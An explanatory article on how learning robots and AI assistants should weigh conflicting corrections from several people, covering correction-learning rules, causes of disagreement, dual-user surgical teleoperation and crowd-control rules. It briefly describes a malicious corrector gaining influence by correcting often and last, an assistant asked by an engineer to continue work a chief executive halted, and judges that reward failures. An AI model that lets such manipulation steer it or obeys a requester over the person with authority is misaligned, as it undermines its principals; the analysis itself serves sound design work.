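# How an adapting AI system should handle conflicting corrections from several people

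## What happens when people correct a learning system in opposite directions?

Many AI systems keep learning after deployment. A robot arm can carry the next cup differently after someone pushes it off its path, and an office assistant can write shorter reports after a reader complains. A *correction* is anything a person does to try to change the system's later behaviour, such as a push, an edit, a spoken or written objection, or a rating. An *adapting system* is one whose later behaviour changes in response to corrections. Anyone who gives a correction is a *corrector*, whether or not they have the right to give it. The system's *principals* are the people and organisations on whose behalf it should act.

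Most research on such systems assumes that only one person corrects them. In homes, hospital wards and offices, several people do, and they disagree. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) observe that the usual methods for adapting a robot to its user model only one person, and that conflicts between users remain largely unexplored. They study a robot that helps with a frailty assessment, where the caregiver and the person being assessed want different things from it.

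### Commands, corrections and where a correction stays

A command such as "make this report shorter" applies to the present action, while a correction such as "keep reports short" applies to later ones. Two opposite commands conflict only if they arrive together, and the conflict ends with the action. Opposite corrections can conflict even when they come weeks apart from people who have never discussed the matter, because the earlier one still affects the system when the later one arrives. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses persistence to distinguish learning after deployment from extra computation on one query. Such learning writes something back that influences later behaviour, whereas the extra computation usually leaves the system unchanged.

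In ordinary speech, a correction to one task is hard to tell apart from a standing rule. "Too long" may refer to one report or to all of them. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that sorts users' objections into three classes. The system does not store objections that concern only the current task. It stores those about a type of situation along with the conditions under which they apply, and keeps the rest as long-term facts or preferences. If it sorts an objection wrongly, it turns a passing command into a standing rule or loses a correction that the user will have to repeat.

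A correction can stay in a model's weights, in a stored memory, or in an estimate of what people want.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave a small language model an add-on set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained it every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs the judge was a second model that read simulated users' reactions. One version of this judge wrongly classified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Such lessons are hard to remove because, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes, systems cannot easily edit, roll back or delete what training has written into weights.

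A stored memory consists of text or database entries that the system looks up before it acts, such as "Ben wants 600 words". According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect, partly because it is hard to locate a given fact in a model's weights. Hou and colleagues add that external memory is easy to write and read, but every use depends on retrieving the right entry. When a team shares one memory, one member's correction also applies to the others.

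The system's estimate of what people want is a set of numbers it uses to score its options before choosing one. Roboticists have worked out in detail how a correction changes these numbers.

### How a robot learns from a push

When a person pushes a robot arm, a conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance. The arm yields, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective. The paper's robot carries a cup to a table and scores each possible path by a weighted sum of *features*, such as the path's length, its closeness to the table and the tilt of the cup. The weights, which are not neural network weights, set how much each feature counts towards the score. The right weights are those the person has in mind, and the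 robot has to infer them.

1. The robot plans the path that scores highest under its current weights and sets off.
2. The person pushes. The robot spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring parts of the path and takes the resulting bent path as its guess at what the person intended.
3. The robot adds up each feature along the bent path, does the same for its own path, and takes the difference.
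4. It shifts the weights in proportion to that difference and plans again.

In one line, with α for the step size:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

If the person pressed the cup down, the corrected path is closer to the table, so the weight on closeness rises. The robot will then also stay low near a second table, where nobody has pushed it. The corrected path does not have to be ideal. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, derive the same rule by assuming only that the person's path is better than the robot's.

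In a test of the method, ten participants corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. They used less force and less time with the learning robot than with a conventional controller. They also rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding their wishes, compared with 1.7 for the conventional controller, but did not find it more predictable.

Even one person's push mixes intended and accidental changes. Someone who presses the cup down, for example, may also tilt it. Losey and colleagues therefore compared the rule above, which updates all features at once, with a variant that updates only the feature that changed most. In simulation, a person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body had to make corrections in 5.24 timesteps on average with the first rule and 3.56 with the variant. The two rules did equally well when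 the simulated person made no errors.

A study with twelve people gave a more mixed result, with one-at-a-time learning showing a clear advantage only for complicated corrections. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with better weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the already correct angle but learned the height less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but people spent no less time or force on the robot.

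Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, so a learner can fit the correction and still learn the wrong preference. In their tests with a cup beside the laptop, no model could learn from robot movements alone that the laptop was what mattered.

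Pushes that look contradictory may also be parts of one plan. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes one arm of a two-armed robot away from an obstacle. This squeezes the grocery bag between the arms, so the person corrects it with a second push. A robot that interpreted each push separately would learn from the first one to squeeze bags. The timing of corrections is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people and found that the robot's behaviour before an intervention helps predict when people will intervene.

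All these methods interpret corrections as coming from one person with one set of wishes. Losey and O'Malley say outright that the weights vary between users and that the robot must learn them from the current one. Over a whole task, the all-at-once rule adds α times the sum of every feature difference so far to the starting weights, without recording who pushed. If one person lowers the cup and another raises it by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the robot ends up as if nobody had touched it. Losey and O'Malley also track how uncertain the estimate is and allow for shaky pushes and some drift in the person's wishes, while other robots estimate whether the features they know can explain a push at all. These more careful models would still treat two people who disagree as one person whose wishes change.

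### Three readers and one report length

An office assistant makes the effect easy to calculate. It writes reports for a team of three. Ana, the team lead, wants 200 words, Chloe wants 300 and Ben wants 600. The assistant keeps a single number, the length of the next report, and each correction moves it halfway to the length requested:

new length = old length + 0.5 × (requested − old)

This has the same form as the robot's rule, with a step of 0.5. It works well when only one person corrects the system. If reports start at 600 words and only Ana objects, they shrink to 400, then 300, then 250, and approach 200.

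Now Ana and Ben take turns. If *a* is the length after Ana's correction and *b* is the length after Ben's, then once the pattern has settled, *a* = (*b* + 200)/2 and *b* = (*a* + 600)/2, which gives *a* ≈ 333 and *b* ≈ 467. Whatever the starting length, the reports end up alternating between these two lengths for as long as both people keep correcting, so neither gets the length they asked for.

Suppose instead that Ben makes three corrections for each one of Ana's. His corrections raise the length from 387 to 493, 547 and then 573, and Ana's next correction lowers it back to 387. The only change is that Ben corrects more often, since he wants the same length as before and has no better reason for it.

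| Who corrects | Step | Shortest | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben in turn | 0.5 | 333 | 467 | 400 |
| Ana once, then Ben three times | 0.5 | 387 | 573 | 500 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe in turn | 0.5 | 286 | 443 | 367 |
| Ana and Ben in turn | 0.1 | 389 | 411 | 400 |
| Ana once, then Ben three times | 0.1 | 484 | 515 | 500 |
| Ana and Ben in turn | 1 | 200 | 600 | 400 |

Over a full round of corrections, the average report length equals the average requested length, because the length returns to where it began and the changes must add up to zero. Every correction counts once in the average request, so a person who corrects three times has three times the influence of someone who corrects once. If Chloe makes no corrections, her preference has no influence. When Ana and Ben take turns with a step of 0.5, the reports settle into a repeating cycle whose shortest length is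 333 words, still above the 300 Chloe would like.

Recency is a second hidden source of influence. With a step of 0.5, the latest request makes up half of the current length, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth, so the last person to correct the assistant before it writes the report has the most influence on the length. A smaller step reduces this advantage but not the advantage of correcting more often, as the rows with a step of 0.1 show. It also makes the assistant slow to learn from anyone. With a step of 0.1, Ana alone would need twenty corrections instead of three to bring a 600-word report down to 250 words or less. A step of 1 works like a memory that replaces the old entry with the new one, so only the last correction counts.

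A correction can outweigh others because it is more recent or because it is counted more times, and neither effect is limited to toy examples. Kongsilp's nightly training replays only the 150 most recent training examples, so older lessons fade as new ones come in. Under one of the two counting schemes in those experiments, a lesson counts once for each step of the attempt, so a lesson from a fifteen-step attempt gets five times the weight of one from a three-step attempt. These choices are sensible for a single user, but with several users they determine whose wishes prevail, even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

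### Five causes of conflict

Changing the step size cannot fix this, because the right length depends on why Ana and Ben disagree, and the assistant's rule uses only the numbers 200 and 600.

People who label data for AI training face the same problem. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of labelling teams. They trace faulty labels to five sources: error, ambiguous instructions, data that cannot settle the question, subjective judgement, and labellers from the wrong population. Retraining a labeller helps with error but does not fix an ambiguous instruction. They warn that managers often treat all low agreement as error, and reject and refuse to pay large numbers of workers whose instructions may have been at fault. The causes differ slightly for corrections to an adapting system, because a corrector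 changes how the system treats other people. Corrections conflict because of error, taste, different circumstances, rank or malice, and any of these can produce the same 200 and 600.

Ben may be wrong, for example if he asks for 600 words because he misremembers a client's template that prescribes 200. The assistant should then check the template and drop his correction entirely, since moving halfway would keep half of the mistake. People also slip while correcting. In the user study for *QuickLAP* (2025), a method that combines pushes with speech, one participant told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while moving it towards the obstacle. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that labellers answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Averaging helps against random slips, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help against a mistake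 that everyone shares. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done its task, and 80% of what the model learned from them was failures they had thanked it for.

When corrections conflict over taste, there is no fact to check. Ben likes detail, Ana likes brevity, and a 400-word report suits neither. The assistant can resolve the conflict with little extra work by writing each of them a separate version. If they must share one document, somebody has to choose an *aggregation rule*, a rule that turns several people's preferences into one ranking, score or policy. That choice is a decision about fairness, which more data about Ana and Ben can't settle.

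Sometimes the two corrections do not conflict, because each is right for a different kind of report. Ana may be thinking of the weekly status update and Ben of incident reports that engineers will consult a year later. Averaging their corrections would then be wrong for both kinds. The assistant needs to know the *scope* of each correction, meaning the people, tasks and situations to which it applies. *MindMemOS* specifies scope by attaching conditions to situation-specific corrections.

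Rank matters when one person has the authority to decide. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests assistants on a case in which a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks the assistant to continue and to post progress on a personal blog. A compromise between the two would make no sense. Similarly, if Ana is responsible for reports that go out in the team's name, the assistant should follow her preference for 200 words in those reports, even though Ben has corrected it three times and she has corrected it once. Her authority does not extend to the notes Ben keeps for himself, so the assistant needs to know what a person's role covers as well as who is speaking.

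Compromise does the most harm when a correction is malicious. For example, a contractor might ask for 600 words because the longer format includes a table of confidential client figures. Any rule that averages corrections gives this person some influence over the outcome, and the arithmetic above shows that they can increase it by correcting often and last. The system should give the correction no weight and reverse whatever it has already changed. Harvey and colleagues classify gaming a labelling task as error, which is reasonable when the remedy is to remove the worker's labels. A system that keeps learning has to distinguish malice from error, because someone who has made an honest mistake will usually accept the facts, whereas a hostile person can change tactics.

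A bare "600" does not contain enough information to tell the causes apart. Asking the same person again later helps distinguish a slip from a settled preference. Harvey and colleagues recommend such repeat checks for labelling, and cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported one. Comparing a person's corrections across kinds of report can show whether circumstances explain the disagreement, and a record of roles can show who outranks whom. None of these checks reliably detects malice, because a hostile corrector can repeat the same request, give a plausible reason for it and use a colleague's account.

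## How do two people share control of one robot?

When two people steer one robot at the same time, it has to move before anyone can find out why they disagree. Engineers have studied this problem in *teleoperation*, where a person moves a handheld device and a distant robot copies the movement. The best-developed example with two operators is surgical training, where an experienced surgeon and a trainee each hold a device that drives the same robot. Motors in the devices push back against the operators' hands, giving them feedback they can feel, called *haptic* feedback.

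A rule that turns several people's simultaneous inputs into one action is an *arbitration* rule. For a trainer and a trainee, it is usually a weighted average:

command = α × trainer + (1 − α) × trainee

The *dominance factor* α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the command comes from each operator. At 1 the trainer has full control, at 0 the trainee does, and at 0.5 they have equal shares. The command is a weighted average of the two operators' inputs at the same instant, and the rule stores nothing. The office assistant's rule for report length was also a weighted average, but it combined each new request with a stored length.

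### What each hand feels

Hashemzadeh, Sharifi and Tavakoli (2016), in *Nonlinear Trilateral Teleoperation Stability Analysis subjected to Time-varying Delays*, apply the weighting to the two handheld devices as well as to the robot. Each of the three machines has a target position that depends on where the other two are. Their α is the trainee's share. With α as the trainer's share, the targets are:

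- robot: α × trainer + (1 − α) × trainee
- trainer's device: α × robot + (1 − α) × trainee
- trainee's device: α × trainer + (1 − α) × robot

The controller calculates the force on each hand from the gaps between the devices and their targets. Suppose the trainer's hand is at 10 mm, the trainee's is at 20 mm, and the robot is exactly on target.

| α (trainer's share) | Robot's target | Target of trainer's device | Target of trainee's device |
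|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 0.7 | 13 mm | 15.1 mm | 10.9 mm |
| 0.5 | 15 mm | 17.5 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 0 | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |

At α = 1, the trainee's device pushes the trainee's hand towards the trainer's position, so the trainee feels the right movement but cannot affect the patient. At α = 0, the trainer feels what the trainee is doing and can judge the trainee's skill. Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest giving the trainee little authority at first and more as the trainee learns. They describe a similar use in rehabilitation, where a patient uses their healthy arm to steer a robot attached to their impaired arm, and a therapist corrects the movement through a second device.

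### Who sets the dominance factor

The earliest of these designs is in *A shared-control approach to haptic interface design for minimally invasive telesurgical training* by Nudehi, Mukherjee and Ghodoussi (2005), who chose α according to the two surgeons' relative skill and experience. The force on each surgeon's hand grew with the difference between their actions and shrank as that surgeon's authority increased, so the surgeon with less control felt a stronger force when they disagreed. In *A Multilateral Impedance-Controlled System for Haptics-Enabled Surgical Training and Cooperation*, Cheng and Tavakoli (2019) credit this design with introducing the dominance factor to surgical training. They also point out that the forces came from the handheld devices, not the robot, so the surgeons could feel each other's actions but not the tissue.

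Khademian and Hashtrudi-Zaad (2012), in *Dual-User Teleoperation Systems*, proposed a controller with six channels that carry signals between the machines. It lets two users interact with each other, the robot and its surroundings, and a parameter, α, adjusts how much authority each user has. The researchers tested the controller with two haptic devices and a simulated robot, and measured what the users could feel with different surroundings, grips and levels of authority.

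Later designs change α during the task. In *A Dual-user Teleoperation System with Adaptive Authority Adjustment for Haptic Training*, Liu, Lelevé and colleagues (2015) calculate it from the trainee's movements relative to a virtual boundary. An overruling function can replace the calculated value at any time. In a demonstration of about 70 seconds, this function first gave the trainer full authority. The trainee had full authority from 13.8 seconds, for evaluation, and the automatic adjustment took over at 18.4 seconds.

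*A force reflection robust control scheme with online authority adjustment* (Motaharifar and Taghirad, 2020) uses a simpler measure. Its controller assigns authority based on the average distance between the trainer's and the trainee's positions over a recent sliding window. Other designs leave the decision to the trainer. *Control of Dual-User Haptic Training System with Online Authority Adjustment* (Motaharifar, Taghirad and colleagues, 2020) lets the trainer hand over or take back authority in real time. In the simulated system in *Robust Impedance Control for Dual User Haptic Training System* (Heidari, Motaharifar and Taghirad, 2019), the trainer takes over by pressing a pedal.

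Judging the trainee by distance from the trainer only makes sense if the trainer is right. If the trainee swerves to avoid a blood vessel that the trainer has missed, the swerve registers as a mistake. A pedal avoids this problem but depends on the trainer noticing trouble in time.

Engineers have studied how to apply a given α far more thoroughly than how to choose one. Cheng and Tavakoli assigned the dominance factors in their experiments at random because they were not studying how to assess skill. There is also little evidence on whether shared control makes better surgeons. *Towards a Dual-User Haptic Training System User Feedback Setup* describes a first attempt to evaluate such systems with users, which mainly revealed technical and organisational problems. Shahbazi, in *Expert-in-the-Loop Multilateral Telerobotics for Haptics-Enabled Motor Function and Skills Development*, notes that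 several studies found benefits from haptic interaction with an expert, while others contradicted those findings.

### Why changing α can make the robot unstable

If the two hands are at 10 and 20 mm and α rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot's target jumps from 17 to 13 mm although neither person has moved. The controller behaves much like springs connecting the machines to their targets, so moving a target can stretch a spring and add energy that neither person supplied. One such change does little harm because damping absorbs the energy. Repeated changes can add energy faster than damping removes it, which makes the robot swing more and more widely.

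A rule that sets α automatically can create a feedback loop. A shaky movement by the trainee raises α, which jerks the trainee's device. The jerk changes the distance the system uses to calculate α, so α changes again. Communication delays make this worse because a force may arrive after the hand has already moved.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues assume that α is constant when they prove their system stable. They add up the energy of the moving machines, the energy stored in the gaps between positions and targets, and the energy exchanged with the hands and the surroundings. They then show that this total can only fall, at the rate at which damping removes energy. If α varies, the total's rate of change gains terms that multiply the rate at which α changes by the distances between the machines. These terms can be positive, in which case the proof no longer works.

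Many designers therefore aim for *passivity*. A passive system never gives out more energy than people and surroundings have put into it, so it can't produce ever larger swings by itself. Liu, Lelevé and colleagues describe each component by the energy it stores and exchanges, so they can connect passive components into a passive whole. They also encode the signals between the devices so that delays don't create energy, and analyse what happens when authority switches.

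Giving both users full force feedback can break passivity. *An Energy Based Approach for Passive Dual-user Haptic Training Systems* adds this feedback to a passive method of sharing authority, then uses a further controller to restore passivity. *An Energy-Based Approach for n-dof Passive Dual-user Haptic Training Systems* extends the method to devices that move in several directions.

These guarantees also depend on the operators, because the proofs usually assume that a human arm is itself passive. Someone who deliberately shook the device to set the robot swinging would violate that assumption. Shahbazi found that researchers had not checked whether the assumption holds for controllers that exchange positions, and examined it in a study with 12 participants and 48 trials. As late as 2023, Motaharifar, Sharifi and colleagues observed in *A dual robust control architecture with variable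 stiffness and damping parameters* that most controllers for this kind of training did not address switches of authority together with overall stability under realistic conditions.

### What an operator without authority can feel

When α = 0 in the equations for the two devices, the target of the trainer's device depends only on the trainee's position, so a trainer who has handed over all control feels the trainee's hand but not the tissue. At α = 1, the trainee has the same problem. *Enhanced transparency dual-user shared control teleoperation architecture with multiple adaptive dominance factors* (2017) attributes this loss of information to using one number, α, to determine both who moves the robot and what each person feels.

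Its solution is to use several factors, which the supervisor and the operator can adjust. The two can also swap roles, and if the robot leaves its planned path, the factors change automatically to restrict the operator's movement. Cheng and Tavakoli describe another earlier design with two factors, one for the trainer's authority over the trainee and one for the trainer's authority over the robot. In their own system, meant for surgery on a beating heart, everyone feels the robot's contact with the heart, whatever their authority. The system also extends the weighted average to any number of operators, whose shares add up to 1. During basic training, a virtual force guides the trainees towards the trainer's position, and it switches off when they begin to operate together.

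People may not realise that they lack control. Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, had 12 pairs share a body in virtual reality. Both partners looked through the eyes of the same figure, whose hands followed a weighted average of their hand movements. Participants judged their share of control well overall, but they overestimated how much they were causing the movements when they could anticipate them. They also moved in much the same way regardless of their share of control. A trainee who knows the next step of an operation could therefore feel in charge while the trainer controls every movement, and the trainer could not tell from the trainee's movements whether the trainee had noticed.

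### Averaging into an obstacle

Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle that extends 20 cm to either side of its path. The trainer steers 30 cm to the left and the trainee 30 cm to the right. Either route clears the obstacle by 10 cm. At α = 0.5, the two commands average to zero and the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

Unequal shares do not help much. The command is 30 − 60α cm to the right of the centre, so the robot hits the obstacle for every α between about 0.17 and 0.83. Shifting authority gradually once the robot is alongside the obstacle does not help either, because the commanded position then crosses the obstacle as it moves from one side to the other.

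Most research on how averaging fails concerns a person who shares control with an automatic controller, but the formula is the same for two people. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that a weighted average assumes each party has only one course of action. If there are several good routes, averaging can turn two safe inputs into a collision, and it is hard to predict when that will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used an automated search to find situations in which shared control fails. It found collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the person and the controller sometimes steered toward opposite sides of an obstacle.

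One remedy is to check the command after averaging. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, take the distance *h* between the robot and an obstacle, minus a safety margin, and require every step to satisfy

change in *h* ≥ −(γ*h* + β*h*³)

where γ and β are positive constants. The closer the robot is to the margin, the less it may approach in the next step. Within this limit, the robot follows the averaged command as well as it can. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the filter kept the robot farther from obstacles and reduced the time it spent inside the safety margin, without making the task harder to complete. The software enforces the limit only approximately and one step at a time, so this is not an absolute guarantee. The filter also does not choose a side. If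 two operators pull equally hard to the left and right, the robot may simply stop in front of the obstacle.

Trautman would replace the average. His method predicts several possible routes for each party and for any moving obstacles, then chooses the most probable combination. It can therefore pair one party's first choice with the other's second choice and send the robot round one side. He also criticises simple safety checks that ignore risky-looking human commands. In his example, a robot waits in a crowded hallway while its operator hears a lift arriving and knows that the crowd is about to clear. Such a check would block the operator's command to go straight ahead. Trautman's examples are imagined, and he acknowledges that nobody knows the required probabilities in advance.

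When a person and a machine disagree, the person is the obvious one to favour. Guler and colleagues use a formula that reduces the machine's share of control as its target moves away from the person's. There is no such default between two human operators, so someone has to decide in advance who prevails. Larger groups can also vote or choose a leader.

### What people gain from feeling each other

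The two operators might agree on which side to pass the obstacle before the robot reaches it if each could feel where the other was heading. In *Shared-Control Paradigms in Multi-Operator-Single-Robot Teleoperation*, Feth, Tran and colleagues (2009) compared people doing a pointing task with a robot alone, in pairs who could only see the shared result, and in pairs who could also feel each other's movements. Working in pairs helped only when the partners had this haptic link.

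Other researchers have studied people who hold the same object or whose hands are connected by a virtual spring. According to the review *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots*, connected pairs perform at least as well as either partner alone, although the partners often feel that the connection hinders them. The review cites Reed's finding that the benefit takes up to 20 trials to appear. Another review, *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation*, reports that a better partner helps more than a worse one, but in some studies even a worse partner improved performance. One explanation is that people use the force they feel through the connection to estimate what their partner is aiming at, which gives them a second estimate of the target.

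Not every study finds that both partners benefit. In *On the Role of Physical Interaction on Performance of Object Manipulation*, Mojtahedi, Fu and Santello (2017) had people balance an object alone with two hands or together with a partner. Only those who did worse alone benefited from working with a partner.

Findings also conflict on whether people keep the benefit. Ganesh and colleagues had pairs follow the same moving target on a screen that rotated their movements, and connected the partners from time to time with a soft virtual spring. People who had been connected later performed better alone than people who had always practised alone. *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation* describes that experiment but found no such gain in its own. In *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults*, people in connected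 pairs made smaller errors than at the start, both on the same day and a week later, while people who practised alone did not improve significantly. However, the two groups' errors did not differ significantly at any point, so the evidence for a lasting advantage is weak.

More recent experiments show how partners combine their plans. Liu, Leib and colleagues (2025), in *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement*, gave 15 pairs a virtual board with a ball on it. Each partner moved one end of the board, and together they had to roll the ball to a target without speaking or seeing each other. In the first experiment, with five pairs, force feedback increased the share of time partners turned the board in the same direction by about five percentage points and shortened the delay between their movements, but they did not finish any faster.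 The second experiment, with the other ten pairs, traced the better coordination mainly to forces from the partner rather than from the ball and board. Pairs took longer when they felt recorded forces unrelated to the task.

The partners in that study had the same information and the same leverage, but one tended to lead and the other to follow, so equal shares of control do not guarantee equal influence. Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, connected the wrists of ten pairs with a virtual elastic band and found another imbalance. Each pair's pace depended strongly on the slower partner. If both partners had followed their own plans, the force between them would have been about twice as large as measured with a soft band and several times larger still with a stiff one. At least one partner must therefore have adapted.

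Without added resistance, both the slower and the faster partners moved faster together than alone. A weighted average of their usual speeds would have slowed the faster partners down, so the pairs did not settle on one. Practice may explain part of the speedup, since everyone moved alone first. Some effects lasted after the researchers removed the connection.

It is less clear that simpler signals can replace force feedback. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), 16 pairs of operators handled an object together using two humanoid robots, one per person. They felt a vibration or heard a sound when a robot touched the object. The operators found the vibrations more effective and easier to interpret, but their measured performance did not match their impressions. They also improved so much during the session that smaller effects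 of the signals would have been hard to detect.

### What a learning system can borrow

The most useful idea for an adapting system is to store an explicit share of authority for each person. The office team could then see and change how much say each person has, which would otherwise depend on how often and how recently each of them had corrected the assistant.

Authority can also vary with performance if there is an independent standard to measure it by. An assistant could give more weight to someone whose past corrections about client templates have proved accurate. It should not measure Ben by his distance from Ana, as Motaharifar and Taghirad measure a trainee by distance from the trainer, because a disagreement about taste doesn't show that either person is wrong.

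The designs that keep everyone connected to the robot suggest that an assistant should keep informing the people it overrules. If it follows Ana's preference, it can tell Ben and show him the result. Ben then doesn't have to guess whether his correction worked, and he can still warn the team if the shorter report leaves out something important.

The dominance factor is much less useful for learning, because it only weights the two people's inputs at a given moment. If a trainee has a share of 0.3, the robot's command never moves more than 30% of the way from the trainer's position to the trainee's, however long the trainee keeps pushing. When the trainer takes over, the trainee's influence ends at once.

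Suppose the assistant uses the same share to scale Ben's corrections. Reports start at 200 words, and each correction now moves the length 15% of the remaining way to his 600, instead of half. His first correction raises it to 260 words. If nobody else objects, ten corrections raise it to 521, about 80% of the way. If the assistant then sets Ben's share to zero, his next correction has no effect, but the reports stay at 521 words.

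## Should a crowd's commands be averaged, voted on or handed to a leader?

With two operators, someone can set each person's share of control in advance. But when dozens of strangers steer one robot over the internet, nobody knows who is skilled, careless or hostile, and people come and go during the task. *Collaborative Teleoperation via the Internet* (Goldberg, Chen and colleagues, 2000) still sees advantages in sharing control. As *Networked Telerobots* (Song, Goldberg and Chong, 2008) summarises the argument, several operators can make fewer errors than one, withstand malicious inputs, contribute different expertise and train newcomers. Whether a group gains these benefits depends on the rule that combines its members' commands.

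### Adding up arrows and counting votes

A patent by Goldberg, Donath and colleagues (2011), *Remote collaborative control and direction*, describes a robot arm that moves the pointer of a Ouija board, a board printed with letters for spelling out answers. Each user moves a mouse away from the centre of a small window. The mouse's direction and distance from the centre form an arrow representing the push the user wants to give the pointer. Every three seconds or so, a server adds up the arrows, which gives the same direction as averaging them, and sends the arm a direction and a speed.

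As with averaged corrections, random slips tend to cancel out. The rule also limits what a saboteur can do, since no arrow can extend beyond the window. If 19 people pull north as hard as they can and one pulls south, the average still points north at 90% of full strength. But if ten pull each way, the arm stops. In *Collaborative control of robot motion* (2001), Goldberg and Chen studied how robust such shared control is to error.

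Averaging works only if the points between people's requests are also acceptable. It fails when two operators steer round opposite sides of an obstacle, because the average path runs into it. Song and colleagues recommend voting when the choices are distinct. Their example is the Tele-Actor, a person with a camera and microphone who goes where an online audience directs (Song, 2009, *The Tele-Actor System*).

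The audience sees a still picture with a question such as "Where should we go next?", and each user places a marker on the picture. A vote lasts about a minute. Every 6 to 20 seconds the picture shows everyone's latest markers, so people can change their minds. Software then groups neighbouring markers and sends the Tele-Actor the most popular choice. The patent also includes a measure of how strongly the audience agrees on one region:

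agreement = (share of markers in the region) ÷ (region's share of the picture)

If 8 of 12 users choose a region that covers a tenth of the picture, the result is about 6.7. Markers spread evenly over the picture would give 1.

Seeing other people's votes helps a group settle on something, but it also makes copying easy. In *Collaborative Tele-directing*, Donath, Spiegel and colleagues (2001) describe a related system that deducted points from users for proposing an action, voting or changing a vote, and gave a bonus to those who had proposed or backed the winner. They wanted to discourage frivolous proposals and speed up decisions. The bonus also gives people a reason to vote for what they expect others to choose, even if they think it is a bad idea. As a check on quality, one version in the patent lets the person carrying out the commands reject the winning one, and its supporters then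 lose some of their votes in later rounds.

Instead of voting or averaging, a system can look for the result that best satisfies the requests as a whole. Song and Goldberg also built a shared camera that chooses its view this way, after each user draws a rectangle around the area they want to see. If two users chose opposite ends of a panorama, an average would show them the middle, which neither had asked for.

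### Legion's five rules

The most informative comparison of these rules comes from Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*. Their system, Legion, lets someone hand over part of their computer screen to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers watch a live video of the screen and send key presses and mouse clicks. Legion combines these inputs by one of five rules:

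- *Solo:* one worker has control throughout.
- *Mob:* every input from every worker goes through in order of arrival.
- *Vote:* at the end of each second, the software counts each worker's latest input, multiplied by that worker's weight, and carries out the winner.
- *Leader:* at the start of each second, the worker with the highest weight takes control, and their inputs go through immediately.
- *Active:* a randomly chosen worker has control until they have sent nothing for five seconds, when another random worker takes over.

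The mob rule has the same weakness as the office assistant that moves halfway towards every request, because whoever presses keys most often has the most influence. The vote rule removes this advantage by counting only one input per worker per second.

The weight in the vote and leader rules is a *reliability weight*, a learned number that sets how much one person's input counts. Legion recalculates it every second:

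new weight = *r* × old weight + (1 − *r*) × agreement with the crowd

Here *r*, a number below 1, sets how much of the old weight carries over, so recent behaviour matters more. Under the vote rule, a worker's agreement is the total weight of everyone who chose the same action, divided by the number of voters.

Suppose five workers start with a weight of 1 and *r* is 0.5. Four press "up" and one presses "left". The agreement is 4/5 for each of the four and 1/5 for the fifth, so each of the four weights falls to 0.9 and the fifth falls to 0.6. If everyone keeps giving the same command, the ratio between the two weights grows by half every second. After ten seconds, each of the four counts about 58 times as much as the fifth, even if "left" is correct.

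The leader rule instead measures agreement by comparing the mix of actions a worker chose with the mix the whole crowd chose, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of proportions. The result is 1 if the mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the example, the four workers score 0.97 and the fifth scores 0.24. These weights level off instead of drifting further apart, but the worker with the highest weight gets all the control, however small the gap.

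### A tea kettle and a spreadsheet

In the first experiment, workers had to drive a small wheeled webcam around some objects and into a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted left when told to go straight. Each trial began with at least three workers available, and an average of about three voted each second. In the second experiment, workers copied a handwritten table from a photograph of a whiteboard into an online spreadsheet. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials per rule and stopped any trial that lasted more than ten minutes.

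| Rule | Robot: finished | Robot: average time | Spreadsheet: finished | Spreadsheet: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56.0 s | – | – |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 205.8 s | – | – |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232.4 s | 0 of 10 | – |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 165.7 s | 9 of 10 | 100.0 s |
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 101.7 s | 9 of 10 | 78.2 s |

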